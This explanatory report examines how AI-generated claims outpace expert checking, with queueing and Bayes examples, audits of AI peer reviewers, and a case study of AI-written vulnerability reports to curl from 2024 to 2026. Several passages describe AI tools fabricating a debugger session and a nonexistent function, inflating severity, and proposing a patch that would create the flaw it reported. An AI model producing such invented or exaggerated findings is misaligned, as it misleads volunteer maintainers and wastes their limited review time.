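# When AI Produces Claimed Results Faster Than Experts Can Check Them

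## Why checking can fall behind claiming

AI systems now write bug reports, mathematical proofs and research papers, and they propose new materials and drugs. Each of these contains a claim, which is a statement that someone presents as a result and that others have not yet checked. A check is any procedure that decides whether the claim is right, from an expert's reading to a laboratory test. Producing a plausible claim used to take expertise and a lot of work, and, as Ma argued in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), this requirement served as a rough filter on what reviewers had to read. AI has made plausible claims much easier to produce without making them easier to check to the same degree.

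Careful prose, tidy figures and a full list of citations used to give busy reviewers some evidence of care. Zong and Zhang (2026) point out in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* that this evidence weakens once anyone can easily produce such polish, which makes checking harder just as the number of claims rises. They call the unresolved claims that pile up "verification debt".

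Whether checking falls behind claiming depends a lot on what sort of check a claim needs. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on AI training, collects tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and anyone can quickly see whether a website works even if a team of engineers spent years writing it. When checks are that quick, a large volume of AI output does little harm.

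### Three kinds of check

Expert reading is the most flexible check. A specialist can judge whether an argument's method suits the question, whether someone has already published the result, and whether the result matters. But experts miss a great deal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* three test papers, each with nine major errors added deliberately. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on errors in epidemiology, notes that reviewers also seldom have the data or code behind an analysis, so they cannot check its most important parts, and would hardly have the time if they could.

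A machine check runs something and reports the outcome. If someone reports that a certain input crashes a program, one run settles whether it does. A crash proves that the program has a fault, but even a thousand runs without one don't rule out a crash on the next input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this point about testing, and *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on his remark, adds exceptions, such as a function with so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all. A run also doesn't settle whether an attacker could exploit the crash. Someone who knows the program has to judge that, as the maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, have learned from the vulnerability reports they receive.

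Mathematics has a stronger kind of machine check. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions can be wrong only if the checking program is wrong, and that program is small enough for people to audit. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. The paper mentions a formal statement in kinetic theory that Lean accepted, but a human reader noticed that it held only trivially, because a class of objects in it contained only the zero function.

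The proof on paper may also differ from the one that Lean accepted. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a chatbot that received a faulty argument for the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When the user asked for this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the proof compiled. The theorem is therefore certain, but the argument on paper is still wrong. For a result as large as the Riemann hypothesis, the effort needed to close such gaps becomes a practical concern.

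Claims about the physical world need an experiment. Reading a paper can't settle whether a predicted compound forms in a furnace or whether a drug helps patients, and a program can at best rerun the calculations behind the prediction. Zong and Zhang rank checks by level and state what each level supports, which is useful because neighbouring levels are easy to confuse. Someone who runs a paper's code can say that the code produces those outputs. Someone who repeats the analysis on substantially the same data can say that the analysis is reproducible. Showing whether the finding holds in another setting requires new, independent evidence, and gathering that evidence is called replication. Experiments can also go wrong (a team can fail to make a valid compound because it got the recipe wrong), and each one lasts as long as the material needs in the furnace or the patients need to respond, so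 extra staff do little to shorten it.

### Load and backlog

Whatever the kind of check, somebody has a limited number of hours for it. The load on a team is

load = (claims arriving per month × hours per check) ÷ hours available per month

The team keeps up on average if the load is below 1, but if the load is above 1, the backlog keeps growing for as long as claims arrive at that rate. Ma states the same condition for science as a whole, that the effort needed to check one piece of work, multiplied by the number of pieces, has to stay within the community's capacity.

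Suppose a team has 200 hours a month to check incoming reports. Each report takes 6 hours, so the team can check 33 a month. If 60 arrive each month, they require 360 hours of work, 1.8 times what the team has available, and the backlog grows by about 27 reports a month. After a year, about 320 reports are waiting. Checking them would take 1,920 hours, or nearly ten months of the team's entire time, even if no new reports came in. To stop the backlog from growing, the team would have to find another 160 hours a month, cut the average check to 3 hours and 20 minutes, or turn away 27 reports a month.

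Delays start before the load reaches 1, because claims arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest textbook model, with one checker and random arrivals, the average number of claims waiting or being checked is load ÷ (1 − load). The average is 1 at a load of 0.5, 4 at 0.8 and 19 at 0.95. A small increase in a team's load may therefore multiply its waiting times.

Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University ran into this problem in their own research. They gave AI agents a choice of topics in optimisation theory and physical science, supplied no scientific ideas, and paid 800 dollars a month for subscriptions. Within a few weeks they had 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes. Reviewing all 53 would take one person over seven months at three working days each, and they think three days is more likely too low than too high.

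People can use AI output without waiting for experts to check it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how this becomes profitable, even as hidden risks accumulate, when the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of human verification. The backlog may then look modest, while the overload shows up later as errors in use.

### The cost of being right

The load formula counts only the time it takes to reach a verdict. A true bug report also needs a repair, so the full cost is

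hours per claim = hours to assess + share true × hours to fix

Suppose the invented team needs 20 hours to fix a real fault. When 5% of reports are right, the average report takes 6 + 0.05 × 20 = 7 hours. When half are right, it takes 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 16 hours. At 60 reports a month, that raises the load from 2.1 to 4.8. Better reports may be quicker to assess, but even if assessment time fell from 6 hours to 2, the average report would take 12 hours.

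The team is much better off by another measure, since it now spends 32 hours for each fault it fixes, down from 140. But it still has more work to do, and it can no longer reduce that work by ignoring the sender. Gusev and Bernal Neira make the same point about research: "Noise could be ignored, but this output merits review."

### What a filter can do

A team with more claims than it has time to check must triage them, deciding which to check first, which to check lightly and which to drop. Changing the order does not by itself change the total hours of work in the queue. Zong and Zhang propose ranking each possible check by how much it adds, divided by the effort it is expected to take. How much a check adds depends on how uncertain the claim is, how much depends on the claim and whether anyone has already looked at it. They have not yet tested the formula.

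In practice, triage often starts with a quick filter, such as a skim by a colleague or a pass through an AI system. The chance that a claim that passes is true depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are true before any filter. In another invented example, 1,000 claims arrive, 2% of them are true, and the filter passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. It passes 18 of the 20 true claims and 49 of the 980 false ones, so about 27% of the 67 claims that pass are true. The 49 are false accepts, meaning wrong claims that pass a check. The 2 true claims that the filter rejects are false rejects, meaning right claims that a check or filter throws out.

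Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer for any set of rates. Write b for the base rate, t for the share of true claims that pass and f for the share of false claims that pass:

share of passed claims that are true = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The same filter gives very different results at different base rates, again for 1,000 claims:

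| Base rate | True claims passed | False claims passed | Share of passed claims that are true | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 10 |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% | 50 |

Even at a base rate of 2%, the filter is worth having, because at 6 hours a check it cuts the work from 6,000 hours to about 400. At that rate, the best way to improve the filter is to reduce false accepts. Passing 1% of false claims instead of 5% would raise the share of passed claims that are right from 27% to 65%, while passing every true claim would raise it only to 29%. At a base rate of 50%, false rejects deserve more attention, because the filter rejects 50 good claims and teams seldom go back to look at what was discarded.

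The confirmation rate is the share of checked claims that turn out to be true. In the 2% example, it is 27% for a team that checks only the claims that pass the filter and 2% for a team that checks all 1,000, although both start with the same claims. A published confirmation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what happened to the claims before the check.

A checker who can sample only a few of a document's claims may also miss the false ones. If one claim in a document of 10 is false and the checker picks 5 at random, the checker misses the error half the time. If the document has 100 claims and still only one error, the same sample of 5 misses it 95% of the time. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka (2026) found in experiments on two fact-checking datasets that adding supported claims around a fixed number of bad ones can make a document more likely to pass while making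 the pass less informative.

### Four responses

Communities that fall behind on checking tend to limit submissions, make submitting harder, require submitters to provide evidence, or automate part of the checking. Many do several of these at once.

A limit on submissions, such as a cap per person, immediately reduces the number of claims that arrive. But if it excludes true and false claims at the same rate, the share of submitted claims that are true stays the same, and some true claims are lost. Charging a fee or requiring more of the submitter's time restores some of the burden that AI removed. This raises the share of true claims only if people with true claims are more willing to accept the burden than people without them, and a fee that a company barely notices may stop a student with a real result from submitting it.

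Requiring evidence reduces the hours each check takes. Ma argues that every reader of a paper has to reconstruct its argument from the prose, repeating work that the author could have recorded once. Ma proposes a "blueprint", a graph in which the author links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Ma concedes that people can generate plausible blueprints, just as they can prose, and has not yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers time. Evidence that a machine can run, such as an input that triggers the reported crash, seems harder to fake.

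Some automated checkers now have measured error rates. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve AI reviewing systems. The best caught about 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies. The choice of model mattered most, with three leading models differing by about 50 percentage points on the same prompt. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes (83%) that a single automated checker flagged in published papers, and the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

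These detection rates are well above the three in ten that the *BMJ* reviewers managed, though the papers and the errors differ too much for a direct comparison. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best single system caught 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information a careful reader should have asked for. Litvak did not measure false positives, and cautions that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the mistakes in ordinary papers.

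Combining reviewers can help a lot when they differ. Pooling the output of every system, for example, raised Litvak's total from 71 to 93. It helps much less when reviewers make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges that was equivalent to about two independent votes. Ma doubts that better AI will be enough on its own, because paper mills and others who gain from volume can keep using cheap, unreliable systems, and somebody still has to check what they send.

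Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest checking AI review the way factories check output that nobody can inspect item by item. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat this whenever the models change. To find false rejections, they would need a second sample, drawn from the claims the AI reviewers rejected. This approach is attractive because the sample size depends mainly on how precisely people want to estimate the error rate, and hardly at all on how many claims arrive.

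## Vulnerability reports to curl, 2024 to 2026

curl, the free tool for transferring data, also comes as a library, libcurl, which programmers can build into their own software. That is how it ended up in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the world has perhaps thirty billion installations. The group that looks after them is tiny. No company owns curl, and seven people make up the security team that checks reports of flaws. Stenberg works on curl full time, but in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) he wrote that the others might have only three hours a week for it.

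The curl team received two waves of reports written with AI within two years. In 2025, many described flaws that didn't exist. From March 2026, most were at least partly right, and they arrived faster than ever. Nearly all the figures come from Stenberg's own posts, slides and weekly letters, and are often rounded. But curl publishes every security report, valid or not, once the team has dealt with it, so outsiders can look up individual cases.

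### From a report to an advisory

Someone who thinks they have found a vulnerability, a bug that an attacker could use to do harm, sends the team a report. For most of this period, reports came through HackerOne, a website where projects can receive them privately. A team member first tries to reproduce the problem. If it is real, the team decides whether it is a vulnerability or, in Stenberg's phrase, "just a bug".

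That decision takes judgement, because curl's disclosure policy doesn't count many real faults as vulnerabilities. Small memory leaks don't count. A crash that a malicious server can cause usually doesn't count, since such a server could do as much harm by stalling or sending endless data. A fault that appears only when a programmer uses libcurl in a way its documentation rules out probably doesn't count either.

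The team gives each vulnerability it accepts one of four severity levels. A LOW flaw is very hard to exploit or unlikely to be exploited, perhaps because it depends on a rarely used option. A MEDIUM flaw is easier to exploit, but usually something else has to go wrong before it becomes serious. A HIGH flaw is serious by itself and not hard to exploit. A CRITICAL flaw lets a remote attacker easily take over a system in a common configuration, without any action by the user.

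Somebody then has to write a patch, trace the flaw to the change that introduced it so that users know which versions contain it, and write an advisory explaining the problem. The advisory for curl's *CVE-2026-11352* (2026), for example, links to the code change that caused the flaw. A reporter notified curl of the flaw on 5 June 2026, and curl released the fix 19 days later. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and curl is one of the organisations that may assign CVE numbers for their own products.

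A CVE makes work for many people outside the project, because companies scan their computers for software with known flaws. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a call for help from a large American power company whose scanner had flagged a copy of libcurl. The company couldn't upgrade the copy because another application had installed it, and only that application's maker could safely replace it.

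From 2019 curl also ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) lists awards of 500 dollars for a LOW flaw and up to 10,000 dollars for a CRITICAL one. The money was meant to attract skilled people. Rejected reports earned nothing, so guessing wasn't worth the effort while reports still took real work to write.

### Reports of flaws that did not exist

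On 4 May 2025, the HackerOne user evilginx reported a serious flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol (*HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, 2025). A malicious server could supposedly make curl corrupt its own memory by sending two streams of data that each depended on the other. The report included code for the server, instructions for reproducing the crash, and output from a debugger, a program that shows what another program was doing when it failed.

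The details fitted together well. The server code sent long runs of the letter A, and the debugger output showed part of the processor filled with the code for that letter, as if the server's data had overwritten curl's memory. The crash was in a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame, a plausible name because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3.

But curl has no such function. Stenberg (2026) went through the report in *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, a talk at the FOSDEM conference in Brussels. The crash does not happen, and somebody or something had made up the debugger session and the processor contents. Stenberg said he had been inexperienced with such reports then and had wasted far too much time on this one. The report had everything a checker normally asks for, so a filter that prioritized detailed reports would have moved it up the queue.

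Stenberg calls such material slop, meaning AI-made text that looks like a serious claim but has no substance. In July 2025 he estimated that slop made up about 20% of the year's reports, and that only about 5% of the reports had described genuine vulnerabilities. The team was then receiving about two reports a week. Poor reports with no obvious sign of AI took the team just as much time.

Three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At a confirmation rate of 5%, the team had to assess twenty reports for each real flaw, which took 30 to 240 hours before anyone started on the repair. Eight reports arrived in one week that July, enough to use up all the time of volunteers who have three spare hours a week.

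At FOSDEM, Stenberg said that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to about one in 20 or 30. His slides put slop at 30 to 70% of submissions, though he cautioned that the exact share is hard to assess. Three of his weekly letters, *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* and those of 20 and 27 December, mention 27 submissions through HackerOne. The team had confirmed two of them, and some of the others took a long time to disprove.

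Stenberg tried several remedies. He added a box to the form where reporters had to declare any use of AI, and this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but this means little to somebody with a new account. He also published the worst examples to shame their senders, which helped a bit. He considered charging a fee, refundable if the report was good, but he thought this would be hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it.

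The bounty still gave people a reason to send weak reports, because asking a chatbot for a flaw costs almost nothing and even a one-in-a-thousand chance at the top award would be worth 10 dollars on average. Stenberg suspected that this was why senders called every flaw critical. curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, having paid more than 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed flaws. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the notice in which the project blamed the bounty for "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

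The awards averaged roughly 1,150 dollars per flaw, which is cheap for a real vulnerability in software this widely used. But the bounty had come to take up many hours of work by people who did not receive the awards.

Other people were already using AI to find real problems in curl at this time. In *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, Stenberg wrote that the team had finished going through 809 possible problems found with tools from two security companies, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real, and the team had fixed those. In mid-December, three vulnerabilities were awaiting publication, and people had found all three with AI tools. Most of the 809 weren't real problems, but the team was working with named people who could answer questions, and it didn't have to treat each item as a possible emergency.

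### More reports, and better ones

When the bounty ended, curl also moved its vulnerability reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, where it keeps its code. The team disliked GitHub's reporting system and returned to HackerOne within weeks. The reports improved from March 2026 onwards, and in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written that April, Stenberg declared the slop problem over. Almost every report now showed signs of AI, but most were very good, and 15 to 16% turned out to be vulnerabilities, slightly above the 2024 rate.

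Curl also received many more reports. In *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, Stenberg counted one every 20 hours on average. By late May the team was getting more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that another 43% or so of reports in 2026 described a real bug that wasn't a vulnerability. Counting the vulnerabilities as well, nearly six in ten reports identified a real problem in curl.

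In the first half of 2025, the team received about nine reports a month, and 5% described real vulnerabilities, or roughly one every two months. It later received one report every 20 hours, or about 36 a month. Of these, 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities, or five or six a month, more than ten times the earlier rate. About 15 more a month described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. By mid-November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in seven years.

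Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing an issue takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a problem, fixing it is usually quick. The team can dismiss a fabricated report when somebody finds the invented function, but with an accurate one it has to decide whether any attacker could use the fault, which is often a close call. One Friday in April, the team confirmed a vulnerability and then reclassified it as a bug the same afternoon.

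AI-written reports also tend to be far too long. The longest in one December week ran to 736 lines. Because many people now run similar tools on the same code, the team also gets detailed duplicates. But the tools often supply working code that triggers the problem, which Stenberg considers a big improvement. Reporters used to find that part hard.

The pressure fell largely on Stenberg. He already worked about 50 hours a week on curl, and in May he wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports. His wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time, and he was worried about his teammates. In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* (2026), he said he had apologized to other contributors because the reports had kept him from reviewing their submitted changes.

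Open source projects usually guarantee nothing, so in theory he could have ignored the queue. But he and some colleagues sell support for curl, which obliges them to provide secure releases, and he felt responsible for code that runs almost everywhere. He asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers, but did not expect many to do so.

### Why the slop stopped

The curl bounty closed at the end of January, and by March the slop had nearly gone. Ending the payments was probably not the only reason, so other projects can't assume that doing the same would work as well for them.

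The weeks in between don't fit this account very well. On 4 February, Stenberg posted that early data suggested ending the bounty "may not make much difference". Eight days later, in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, he reported that fewer submissions were arriving, but that slop had already turned up in the new inbox, which offered no bounty. He pointed out that the move to GitHub might also explain the drop.

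Then curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports, and the reports became both better and more frequent. When a reader asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Nearly all the reporters were using AI, and its findings were now usually right, which supports his explanation. If payment had been the main problem, one would expect its removal to leave a smaller number of careful human reporters.

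When Stenberg asked on Mastodon, a social network, whether other maintainers had seen the same change, people from more than two dozen projects said they had, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. curl's decision to stop paying bounties can't explain the change in those projects. He called the poll unscientific, and people with the same problem were probably the most likely to answer. An audience member at FOSDEM said that security reports to their project had risen by 600% during the earlier flood, although it had never offered a bounty.

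Better tools therefore look like the main reason, but removing the bounty may also have played a part. Some people had surely been sending guesses for the money, and without it they had less reason to try, whatever model they used. However, Stenberg had noticed in 2025 that many senders of bad reports sincerely believed they were helping. Separating the two causes would require comparing curl with a similar project that kept its bounty through the same months.

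Removing the reward risked driving away skilled researchers. Either they stayed or others replaced them, since the number of confirmed flaws reached a record. Some of the reports came from companies that develop AI tools for finding flaws. Aisle alone accounts for 35 published curl vulnerabilities. Such companies have reasons besides a 500-dollar award to examine famous code.

### Two scans by Anthropic's tools

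In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it first offered only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. Someone with access ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code, and Stenberg received the results on 6 May. They listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one and rated it LOW severity. The team judged another to be a bug but not a vulnerability, and the other three to be false alarms about documented behaviour.

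The scan also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over Mythos was "primarily marketing". He acknowledged that it might do better elsewhere, and curl was a hard test because earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. A scan in June had a similar result. *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* reports that an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues, and that the curl team treated one of them as a vulnerability.

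In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open source projects and reports its findings to them. Early on 5 November an automated email listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 rated LOW and one MEDIUM, along with 23 ordinary bugs. This was most likely the largest single batch of security claims the project had received that year. Stenberg entered the 45 into curl's public issue tracker over several days so that they would not all reach his colleagues at once. Their verdicts are below, next to those on the Mythos scan.

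| | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Plain bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs | 3 | 3 |
| Backwards | 0 | 1 |

OSS Scanner was right that something needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), far above the figure for ordinary reports, but the fault was a vulnerability in only five (11%). All five were LOW severity, including the one that Anthropic's analysis had rated MEDIUM. Stenberg described the reports as high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

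Many of the faults had also never affected a user. People normally report a bug because curl did something they didn't want, whereas AI tools find bugs in combinations of options that may never occur in practice. These bugs still take time to fix. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November.

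The backwards finding is the most worrying of the 45. It described correct behaviour as a flaw and proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it reported. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to apply such patches automatically, even from a source that is right nine times in ten.

### The flaw that could not wait

Stenberg wrote in November that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. But on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had already used the same scanner to find and report one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which became CVE-2026-92392.

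The flaw affected uploads over HTTP/2, an older version of the same protocol. A malicious server could interrupt an upload in a way that made curl release a piece of memory but keep a pointer to it. curl might then store data from the server in that memory and later treat part of it as the address of code to run, which would let the server run its own code on the user's machine. Programmers call this kind of error a use-after-free.

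The team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it HIGH rather than CRITICAL because an attack would be very difficult. The victim has to upload a file of roughly the right size to the attacker's server, and the attacker has to predict how curl arranges its memory, which differs from one system to another. A failed attempt would most likely just crash the program. Even so, the team brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, and fixed 21 other vulnerabilities in it.

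curl had published only two other HIGH flaws since 2021, the last of them in October 2023. One of the 81 vulnerabilities that it confirmed in 2026 by mid-November was therefore urgent, and it came out of a stream of several hundred reports that were mostly about minor faults. This is why the team can't simply stop reading. A filter that dropped reports from sources with a record of exaggeration might well have dropped this one. In this case the report was excellent, with a complete setup for reproducing the attack, and a quick look was enough to show that it deserved attention.

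### Closing the door, raising the bar and working in public

By the time of that report, the team had already stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to reduce its load. In July 2026 it closed its HackerOne form and ignored security emails, but kept its commitments to customers with support contracts. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the relief as almost immediate. Maintainers took holidays, reviewed neglected contributions and worked on code they liked. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

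This carried some risk. The rules for organisations that assign their own CVE numbers require a reply within 72 hours for some critical flaws, and curl had decided not to follow them. No emergency arose. Tong's report came six weeks after the team reopened, but if it had arrived at the start of July, it could have gone unread for a month.

At April's rate, about 40 reports would have arrived while the form was closed, and the team expected many of them at once when it reopened on 3 August. The first came within 30 minutes, but *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* records only seven by the end of the week, which is about normal. One was a real vulnerability of LOW severity. Some researchers may have lost interest or turned to other projects, and others may have been slow to return.

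The relief didn't last. *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* mentions an "extensive queue" of reports, most of them from Aisle, and the team had stopped assessing reports for a few days to get a release out. Stenberg doesn't say how many of the queued reports dated from July. The closure was justified because it gave tired people a rest, but it didn't increase the number of reports they could handle afterwards.

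In the autumn the team began to look harder at whether a flaw could hurt any actual user before calling it a LOW vulnerability, and it now classes far-fetched cases as bugs. It had discussed dismissing all LOW flaws, but the CVE system allows appeals, and if curl refuses a CVE number for a real vulnerability, another organisation can assign one. A reporter had already taken curl through such an appeal in February.

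The new standard saves the work of writing advisories and spares everyone who would have had to respond to the CVE, but the maintainers must still assess each report, which takes most of the time. Mistaking a vulnerability for a plain bug does moderate harm, because curl still fixes the bug but people on older versions get no warning to upgrade. The change also makes the confirmation rate harder to compare over time. Some of the 36 OSS Scanner findings that became plain bugs might have counted as LOW vulnerabilities in the spring, so the new standard may explain part of the gap between OSS Scanner's 11% and the earlier 15 to 16%.

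The largest change took effect on 26 October. Reporters now have to submit LOW and MEDIUM severity flaws publicly, as ordinary GitHub issues, and only HIGH and CRITICAL ones stay private. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions quickly proved to be below HIGH, so nearly all reports should now be public. Stenberg admits that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share it by commenting on whether a flaw matters, proposing fixes and checking other people's fixes. Checking fixes would help a lot, because whenever the curl team announces them, researchers run AI tools over them to look for similar mistakes that the team missed.

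The drawback is that attackers can read the issues too, so they learn of a flaw when somebody reports it. Most users get the fix only with the next release, which may be weeks away. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but sees no way to avoid it. He accepts it only for flaws below HIGH, which are hard to exploit or need other things to go wrong. Somebody might post a HIGH flaw in public by mistake, but he thinks this is unlikely because researchers almost never understate the severity of their findings. The team didn't raise the severity of any of the 45 findings from OSS Scanner, which fits that pattern.

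After three weeks, it was too early to tell whether outsiders would do much of the work. The maintainers had made the first decisions on the November batch themselves, and Stenberg was still asking readers to comment on open reports, review advisories and send in fixes.

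## Large-scale bug finding and the queue for fixes

Curl's maintainers had to check almost every report themselves, including those from companies with far more staff. A company that scans other people's software can check its own findings first and report only those that pass. That spares maintainers most of the false alarms, but they still have to review and release a fix for each real flaw. Fixes have fallen far behind findings.

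Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular open source project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and a less popular one about one a month. By March 2026, some projects were receiving hundreds at once, often from people who didn't know enough to answer questions about what their AI tools had found. Scanning takes little time. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) reports that the foundation scanned 230 of its code repositories over three days in August 2026, using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model.

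### Checking before reporting

In November 2026 GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, published the results of a pilot in which their own staff did the first check of AI findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026) write in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six open source projects.

The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 describes the steps in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). A Microsoft model called MAI Cyber scanned the code. GitHub Security Lab, a team of security researchers, then removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab tested the remaining findings by hand, confirmed each problem was real, and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. Providing a fix matters because AI reports rarely come with one, as Stenberg told other network engineers that October.

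If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in 20 reached a maintainer. Some of the discarded findings were duplicates of real ones, so this is not the share of findings that were real. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program that took part, said it usually takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before work on a fix can start. At that speed, maintainers would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read 2,000 reports, but the pilot left them only 99, which take about 50 to 100 hours.

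Microsoft and GitHub paid for the researchers' manual checks, which took about two days per project. That comes to about an hour of work per report if one person checked each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked on every project.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached an official release. The other 44 flaws may have been waiting for attention, or the maintainers may have rejected some of the reports. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

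All six projects had received money from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, so they may have been better able to respond than a typical project. The filter could also have discarded real flaws. To estimate how many, someone would have to recheck a random sample of the discarded findings, as Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest for AI reviewers.

Microsoft used the same scanning system, codenamed MDASH, on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Zhang reports in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2026) that the kernel's developers merged 38 fixes and that 33 of the flaws received CVE numbers. The researchers demonstrated that eight of the flaws let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The kernel project assigns CVE numbers very readily, so the 33 aren't directly comparable with the few findings curl accepts as vulnerabilities. The 38 merged fixes are better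 evidence that the reports were worth reading.

GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private programme after a wave of AI-generated reports, as Hale (2026) describes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. GitHub's Security Lab has a researcher check every report that its AI audits produce, according to Zorz (2026) in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*.

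### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic has scanned far more projects. Under Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for Mythos, it also used the model to examine open source code. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) covers findings since November 2025, including those by its other models. On 2 November 2026 it showed the following:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
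| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Six firms review the candidates for Anthropic. They reproduce each problem, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write the report. In a year they have reviewed about one candidate in six, and the backlog is growing quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, reported over 29,000 candidates, of which roughly 6,000 had been reviewed. Within a month, the dashboard showed almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

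The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. This rate measures whether the bug exists, not whether the maintainer considers it a vulnerability, so it includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer probably won't fix, for example because an attacker could never reach the code. The nearest equivalent at curl is the 91% of OSS Scanner findings that pointed to something worth fixing, rather than the 11% that the team accepted as vulnerabilities. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings for review, so the rate could be quite different among the 31,590 unreviewed candidates.

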